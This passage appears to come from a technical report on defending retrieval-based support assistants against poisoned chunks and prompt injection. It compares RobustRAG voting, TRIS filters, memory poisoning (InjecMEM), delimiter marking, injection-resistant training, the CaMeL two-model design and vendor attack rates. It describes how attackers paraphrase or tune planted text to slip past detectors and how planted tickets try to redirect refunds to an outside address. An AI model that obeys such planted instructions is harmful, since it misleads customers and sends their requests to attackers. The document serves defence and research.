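For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG uses a plain majority vote. The attacker can't change the result if, among the honest chunks, the leading answer is ahead of the next one by more votes than there are planted chunks. In the example with one planted chunk, the official address leads by three votes to none, so the result is safe. With three planted chunks, it leads by only two, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

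No counting rule can remove this limit. Xiang and colleagues point out that when there are as many planted passages as useful honest ones, even a person relying only on those passages couldn't answer correctly. In their tests with ten passages, no question had a guaranteed correct answer once five were planted.

The method worked well when one passage out of ten was planted. The test used 100 short-answer questions about the news and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Without a defence, two kinds of attack succeeded in 66% and 80% of cases. With the keyword version of the method, each succeeded in 15%, and 72% of the answers were correct under these two attacks. The formal guarantee covered only 38% of the questions, because it includes only those whose answers stay correct whatever the attacker puts in the planted passage.

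With this model, answering from separate passages took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also works poorly when an answer depends on two chunks, for example when one identifies the customer's router and the other gives the warranty for that model. The operator can group neighbouring chunks, but this leaves fewer votes. Five chunks in groups of two make three groups, so two planted chunks could control a majority.

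Attackers can often get enough chunks into the prompt to win a majority vote. In Karunanidhi's test, three planted exchanges per question took three of the 15 places, so a vote could still produce the right answer. Three planted chunks would be a majority of the five in the help desk's prompt, and PoisonedRAG's five texts could take every place. Retrieving more chunks helps only if the additional ones are not planted and contain the right answer.

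### Counting sources instead of chunks

If the three planted chunks came from one customer's account, the help desk could give that account a single vote. The official address would then win by two votes to one. The software would group chunks by their recorded author before counting votes and treat copies of the same text as one source.

An attacker can respond by opening three accounts. Honest sources may not be independent either, since ten customers can repeat the same mistaken forum post. Xiang and colleagues don't use search rank or dates to decide between passages, because an attacker can manipulate both.

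The company's own record that a chunk belongs to its published refund terms is much harder to fake. For a refund address, the help desk can let that one chunk override any number of tickets. This works for questions the company has already answered, but not for a rare fault that the manuals never mention.

A vote is also weakest on rare faults. If only one chunk contains a fix and the other four produce "I don't know", the threshold in the example is 0.5 and the fix survives. This preserves an honest technician's fix but would also let a planted one through.

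### Three filters in sequence

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, a paper from September 2026, combine a set-level check with two checks on individual documents:

- **Clustering** turns the retrieved documents into vectors with a second embedding model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- **An overlap check** compares the query with the first 20 tokens of each document and drops documents that repeat it almost word for word.
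- **A consistency check** has a language model answer the query from memory, then drops documents that strongly contradict its answer.

The test used 100 general-knowledge questions, with five PoisonedRAG texts planted for each and 50 documents retrieved per question. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the answers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. In the last column, the attacker had also tuned the texts with full access to the search model.

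| Filters switched on | Standard attack | Tuned against the search model |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Overlap check | 4% | about 71% |
| Consistency check | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and overlap check | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and consistency check | 11% | 28% |
| Overlap and consistency checks | 3% | 68% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

The overlap check provided nearly all the protection against the standard attack, because those planted texts begin with the question. Kumar and Sahaym found the same weakness in other published tests. When Munir and colleagues paraphrased the question at the start of each planted text, the overlap check removed only one document per 100 queries. On average, 4.97 of the five planted texts still reached the top 50. With clustering and the overlap check on, the paraphrased attack succeeded 32% of the time, compared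 with 3% for the unparaphrased version.

Adding the consistency check reduced this to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but each query took 16 to 19 seconds longer. The check relies on what the model learned in training, and it returned no verdict on any of ten questions about later events. The model is also unlikely to have learned the router maker's refund address in training, so the check would do little for the ticket in our example.

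TRIS also failed when it retrieved only five documents, the number the help desk uses. Attacks then succeeded in 85% to 93% of cases, compared with 3% to 4% when it retrieved ten or more. Munir and colleagues blame the clustering, which is unreliable with so few documents. Another likely cause is that five planted texts can take all five places, and TRIS returns the unfiltered documents if its filters reject every one. In that case, a help desk should instead tell the customer that it has no reliable answer.

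Neither RobustRAG nor TRIS was clearly better. In a rerun on 30 questions per collection, with better settings than in the main comparison, RobustRAG let through 3.3% of attacks on questions that need several documents and answered 66.7% correctly. TRIS had let through 14% and answered 58% correctly on 100 such questions. On the general-knowledge questions, RobustRAG answered only 36.7% correctly, while TRIS had answered 74%. Munir and colleagues used a simplified version of RobustRAG that needed 31 to 36 model calls per query, while TRIS needs one without the consistency check.

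### Text tuned by software

An attacker can also use software to search for wording that has the desired effect on a model. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) did this for AI agents that save past conversations and retrieve them later. The attacker has one conversation with the agent, which the agent stores. When somebody later asks about the same subject, the agent may retrieve the planted record and give the attacker's chosen reply. Tuning the text required access to the answering model's weights, which is realistic for agents built on openly available models.

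They then placed four common detectors between the memory and the prompt. One measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly.

| Filter | Planted record retrieved | Attack succeeded overall | Harmless records blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Small language model as judge | 36.2% | 27.3% | 0.65% |
| Protect AI classifier | 39.1% | 29.8% | 0% |
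| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 35.2% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 0% | 0% | 71.8% |

The first three detectors missed at least three quarters of the successful attacks. A lower threshold would probably stop more attacks, but it would also block more harmless records. The two classifiers read only the first 512 tokens of each record, so they could miss a command near the end. The judge was a small model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

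The perplexity filter stopped the attack completely, because text tuned this way tends to look unnatural. But the threshold that did this would also have blocked most of the harmless records. Perplexity filtering wouldn't help against MIRAGE, whose planted documents were about as predictable as genuine ones.

Attackers can tune text against a detector in a similar way. Protect AI's classifier and Prompt Guard are free to download, so an attacker can reword a ticket on their own computer until its score falls below the threshold. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed all 12 published defences they tested, including four detectors, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

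Many of the successful texts looked like routine business content and did not openly tell the model to disregard its user. A detector could catch them only by flagging more harmless text too. After every attempt, the automated attack received the detector's score, which a help desk would never show to a customer. But people in a public competition also got past the detectors, with less information.

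### What filters still cost an attacker

Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors worth having because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Such attacks seem to be the most common. Most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages were crude, although their search could find only familiar phrases. A help desk that crawls forum pages will probably encounter similar injections.

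Filters also make a careful attack more work. To redirect refunds without being caught by the checks in this section, an attacker has to avoid obvious commands, match customers' questions without copying them, and perhaps file several tickets from different accounts. Each extra ticket gives staff another record they might notice. None of this stops a determined attacker, and a language model can do much of the writing.

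Whether a weak filter is worth running therefore depends mostly on how much harmless text it removes. In tests by Tian and colleagues, the two classifiers prevented 16% to 25% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and blocked no harmless records. The help desk could reasonably keep a filter like that, as long as it doesn't assume that a chunk is safe because it passed.

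## What limits the damage when a malicious chunk gets through?

No filter stops every attack, so a help desk has to plan for a malicious chunk that reaches the model. Many researchers and companies now assume the model will sometimes follow an instruction in retrieved text, and they limit the damage that can result.

### Why critics don't accept a filter as a security boundary

A security boundary works regardless of what the attacker writes. If a customer doesn't have permission to read a database table, rewording the request won't give them access. A filter only estimates whether text is hostile, so an attacker can reword the text until the filter misjudges it.

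Willison has often argued that 99% is a failing grade in security. Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of catching each malicious ticket, independent of the others. An attacker who files 20 differently worded tickets has an 18% chance of getting at least one past the filter, and with 100 tickets the chance is 63%.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes filtering as "a contest of coverage against an adversary who can rephrase". *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI, too, has stopped treating prompt injection as a simple matter of filtering input. The company now compares these attacks to social engineering, in which a con artist talks an employee into doing something. Companies can't hire people who are impossible to fool, so they limit how much one employee can pay out without a second signature.

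Barach, one of these critics, still keeps filters as an extra layer and as a source of evidence for human reviewers. The critics object to relying on them, for example by letting the help-desk assistant send email because a classifier checks the tickets first.

### Marking retrieved text as data

Marking the retrieved text requires fewer resources than the other alternatives. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, does this in three ways. The first puts delimiters around the text. The second puts an unusual character between its words, so the mark runs through the whole passage. The third encodes the text, for example in Base64, and works only with a model that can decode it reliably. In each case, the developer uses the system prompt to explain the mark and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

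An attacker who can reproduce the delimiters can defeat them, since a ticket that contains the closing delimiter could make the rest of its text look like the developer's. Barach's software therefore deletes any delimiters from a document before wrapping it. The delimiters and the warning add only about 55 tokens to the prompt, so there is little reason to leave them out.

But the model still has to respect the mark, and in Pai's test delimiters stopped only about a quarter of the attacks.

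### What did ResumeShield attack?

Barach's paper, from September 2026, reports a much better result for delimiters. The paper covers software that screens job applications, where the applicant writes the document that the model judges. Barach generated 104 artificial résumés and planted an instruction in 72 of them, such as an order to give the applicant the top rating. Eight of the nine placements hid or disguised the instruction, and the ninth left it in plain view. Half of the instructions used well-known phrases, and the other half were paraphrases that Barach wrote to evade the filters.

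| Defence | Successful attacks out of 72 |
|---|---:|
| None | 72 (100%) |
| Removing known attack phrases | 44 (61.1%) |
| Removing hidden page elements | 24 (33.3%) |
| All three filters, including character cleaning | 12 (16.7%) |
| Delimiters and a warning, no filters | 0 |
| Filters, delimiters and a warning | 0 |

This test used a short program in place of a language model. The program followed the instructions it recognised outside the delimiters but never those inside them, so the zeros were the only possible result. Barach acknowledges this, expects a real model to obey some of the instructions inside the delimiters, and says that testing live models is the most important next step.

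The test also doesn't establish Barach's conclusion that separating data from instructions works better than filtering, whatever the exact numbers. Delimiters alone beat the three filters only if the model obeys fewer than 16.7% of the instructions inside the delimiters. If a real model ignored delimiters as often as the one in Pai's test, about three quarters of the attacks would succeed, and the filters would work much better.

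The filter results are more informative, although they assume that the model obeys whatever gets through. The 12 attacks that got through appear to be paraphrases, either undisguised or disguised with invisible or look-alike characters. Cleaning turned the disguised ones back into readable text, but the phrase list didn't match the wording. A separate detector had already flagged the odd characters, so a company that held every flagged résumé for review would have let only four attacks through, or about 6%.

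All four were in plain view. Barach argues that few applicants would risk this, since a recruiter might open the file and see an instruction to the screening software. Someone who writes a support ticket takes less risk, since staff rarely reread old tickets.

Hidden injections do occur in practice. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés, around 1% of which contained them. That is a far higher rate than Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, perhaps because job applicants know that software will screen what they submit.

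### Training the model to ignore orders in data

A mark works better if the model has learned what it means. StruQ reserves special delimiter tokens for the application's developer and removes them from incoming data. It then trains a model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign adds pairs of answers, one to the user's request and the other to the planted instruction, and trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, extends the idea from two levels of authority to several.

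Training gives the model a strong tendency to ignore injected instructions, but an attacker can still overcome it. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the adaptive attack beat SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, about a fifth of the time. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences, including StruQ and another descendant of SecAlign.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks can contain many copies of the same one, so its size is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

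### Should a chunk outrank the customer?

Developers who rank sources disagree on where retrieved text belongs. Ahmed and colleagues put it above the user, while OpenAI's format for gpt-oss puts it last.

Ahmed's order is defensible when the company controls the corpus. If a customer insists that the refund period is 180 days and the published terms give 30, the assistant should believe the terms. But the ranking also determines which instructions the assistant follows. Suppose the customer asks for official addresses only, and the planted ticket tells AI assistants to send refund requests to an outside address. The assistant would follow the ticket under Ahmed's order and the customer under OpenAI's.

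Text ranked last can still have authority, because a ranking only settles conflicts. The customer in our example asks how to get a refund. The ticket's instruction doesn't contradict this request, so a model that applies the ranking correctly could still follow the instruction. In its 2024 work on the hierarchy, OpenAI trained the model to ignore any instruction in third-party text, whether or not it conflicted with another one.

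The help desk can apply different rules to facts and instructions. It can trust its published terms over the customer on the length of the refund period, while ignoring any instruction to call a tool that comes from a chunk, even a chunk of those terms. The developer also has to keep chunks out of the user's message.

### Keeping the model that reads away from the tools

In 2023 Willison suggested using two models, so that the one that reads untrusted text can't act on it. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, develops this idea. A privileged model writes a short program from the user's request without seeing the retrieved text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the retrieved text and returns values to the program. A separate interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

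If a customer asked the assistant to send in a refund request, the program might look like this:

```
chunks  = search("refund requests")
address = reader(chunks, "Where do refund requests go?")
send_email(address, customer_request)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before either model reads a chunk, so nothing in a ticket can add a fourth line that looks up other customers' records. The ticket can still change the value of `address`, so the interpreter checks where the address came from before sending the email. A policy can forbid sending to an address found in a ticket. Ordinary code enforces this policy, so it holds even if the ticket controls the reading model's output.

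This protection makes the system less flexible. A repair guide may refer owners of older routers to a different procedure, and a program written in advance can't follow that referral unless the privileged model included a branch for it. Somebody also has to write the policies. Later designs make other trade-offs. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes, but labels data by trust and can block a risky tool call that untrusted data has influenced. Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against a list of what the task allows.

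In a simpler arrangement described by the trade site AI News, a small "sanitiser" model opens web pages and passes plain-text summaries to the main model. The sanitiser has no permissions, so hijacking it does no direct damage. But its summary could repeat the planted instruction to the main model, which does have permissions. The arrangement is safer if the sanitiser can return only a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list.

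Separated designs help most when an assistant has tools. If the help desk only writes answers, the reading model's text goes straight to the customer, and an outside address in that text can cause harm without a tool call.

### Limits on tools, links and outgoing data

An assistant that only answers questions doesn't need an email tool. If an assistant has to start refunds, the company can give it a single tool that opens a case for the logged-in customer. The code, rather than the model, would supply the customer's account number and the destination. Supabase's read-only mode similarly limits an assistant.

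An agent that is blocked from sending email can still leak data through web searches. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes research by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg on agents that can read internal files and search the web. A search request goes to an outside server, so the search terms can carry private data. A company can prevent this by switching off web search for the rest of a task once the agent has read both untrusted text and private files.

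Google uses rules of this kind in Workspace, its office software suite. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes several layers of defense. The fixed rules include asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning web addresses, and restricting which tools the assistant can use one after another. A central policy engine controls these rules, so staff can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also uses trained detectors and language model checks, and trains its Gemini models to ignore instructions in data.

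Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. It generates variations of them to retrain and test the defences, then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each new defence. Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell which layers provide most of the protection. But Google doesn't rely on training alone, even though it trains its own model.

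### Approval by a person and checks on the answer

Human confirmation is useful for rare actions with serious consequences, such as a large payment, if the person confirming knows enough to judge them. A customer waiting for a refund may approve any address on the screen, so a company employee who knows the correct address would be a better choice. The confirmation screen should show the actual recipient and message instead of the model's description of them.

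An agent's answer can look normal even when the agent has been hijacked. Gray Swan, which runs competitions in attacking AI models, challenged people to hijack agents without the user noticing. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model. An agent's log may show what happened, but few users will read through hundreds of tool calls to find it.

Output checks examine the finished answer before the customer sees it, and they were the most effective single layer in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. They work particularly well when correct answers come from a short list. For example, software can extract every email address, phone number and link from an answer and compare them with the company's own, which catches an outside refund address however it was presented in the ticket.

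Such lists need care, since EchoLeak got data out through an address on Microsoft's list. They also can't be used to check advice written in ordinary sentences, such as telling customers to wait 60 days before asking for a refund.

### How often do current models obey planted instructions?

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in its September 2026 system card, the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1. One test used Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which covers coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or moving money.

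Anthropic reports that a single prompt injection attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, while an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% when the model controlled a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

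Anthropic's other tests used stronger attackers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with both models using extended reasoning. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario, except in the browser test, where they had ten.

| Test | Fable 5.1 without safeguards | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
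| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Control through the screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

In the coding tests, Opus 5's rate on the same 40 scenarios was 2.68% with one attacker and 90.93% with the other, so a low rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. Gray Swan had trained both attackers on those scenarios, an advantage that a stranger filing tickets wouldn't have. But the browser attacks were written against the older Opus 4.7, so the zeros in those tests don't show what an attacker could do after studying the safeguards.

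A request may also go to a different model from the one the customer chose. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a possible cybersecurity risk, they pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the harder coding test. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may overstate the newer model's resistance to attacks, since the classifiers could have diverted the most dangerous ones.

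OpenAI's models are also weaker against indirect injection than direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which were 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The model therefore failed against about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so these numbers don't show which company's models are safer.

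Independent testing would help if it also adapted to each model. NIST recommends adaptive tests because new attacks can succeed against systems that resist known ones. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method, based on a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. This is useful because a single percentage can combine the effects of several variables. Anthropic's coding result for Fable 5.1, for example, combines two models and several classifiers.

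### Do stronger models make chunk checks unnecessary?

Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 a single attack on Opus 4.6 through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In Anthropic's September test, only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, though the tests may not be identical. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

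This weakens the case for an aggressive filter. Suppose the planted refund ticket reaches 300 prompts a month and succeeds at Fable 5.1's average rate of 0.1%. The help desk would expect one bad answer every three months or so. At 1,000 queries a day, a filter that wrongly removed 1% of harmless chunks would remove about 1,500 of them a month. If the ticket instead succeeded one time in 35, it would produce about nine bad answers a month, and the choice would be less clear.

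These estimates use averages, so a ticket whose wording happens to work could mislead far more customers than estimated. The benchmarks count serious actions, but a model that refuses to move money on a stranger's orders might still repeat a refund address from a ticket.

Results against one set of attacks may not hold for the next. The Decoder reported in July that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September, when Anthropic switched the safeguards off, attacks succeeded in seven of a different set of 110 scenarios. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from PromptArmor, the security company that tested Rovo, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models.

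Anthropic still checks tool results in many of its products before the model acts on them, much as a chunk filter checks retrieved text, and a second classifier can block dangerous tool calls. In the harder coding test, checking tool results cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. A persistent attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the check.

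A help desk with a strong model can use a milder filter that rarely removes harmless text. It still needs the source check, because being better at ignoring commands doesn't help the model determine which of two refund addresses is right.

### A false policy contains nothing to disobey

If a forum post falsely claims that the company extended its refund period from 30 days to 180, the model can correctly treat the post as data rather than instructions and still tell a customer that there are five months left to request a refund. Barach makes the same point about false qualifications stated openly on a résumé, which the screening model evaluates as its developer intended. According to the résumé study Barach cites, false qualifications can work more reliably than planted instructions, because many systems extract facts such as years of experience before scoring the applicant.

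CaMeL's separation has the same limit. The privileged model might write a safe program to look up the refund period, and the reading model would still return 180 days. Knowing where the number came from helps only if a policy uses that information. The help desk could require that refund periods, prices and addresses come from its published terms, and use tickets only for repair tips and fault reports.

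### The planted ticket in a system with limits

A customer asks how to get a refund for a router that failed under warranty. The retriever returns the planted ticket, a chunk of the published refund terms and three other chunks. Suppose the chunk filter misses the instruction in the ticket.

The software puts the five chunks in the tool role, with the ticket marked "customer message, unverified". A strong model will probably ignore the instruction and give the address from the terms. If it tries to forward the customer's request instead, it can't, because it has no email tool. Its only available action is to open a refund case, and the code sends every case to the company's own staff.

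The model might also write the outside address in its answer. The output check finds that the address isn't on the company's list, blocks the answer, and has the model write another without the ticket in its prompt. The customer waits a few seconds longer and gets the right address. The software then holds the ticket for review, which keeps it out of the prompts for about nine other customers whose queries would have retrieved it that day.

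If the ticket had contained a claim that refunds go faster for customers who wait 60 days, the output check would have had no address to compare. The model could correct the claim by using the published terms, if they give a deadline. Otherwise the customer might follow the advice, even though it is marked as coming from another customer, and wait until the refund period has ended.
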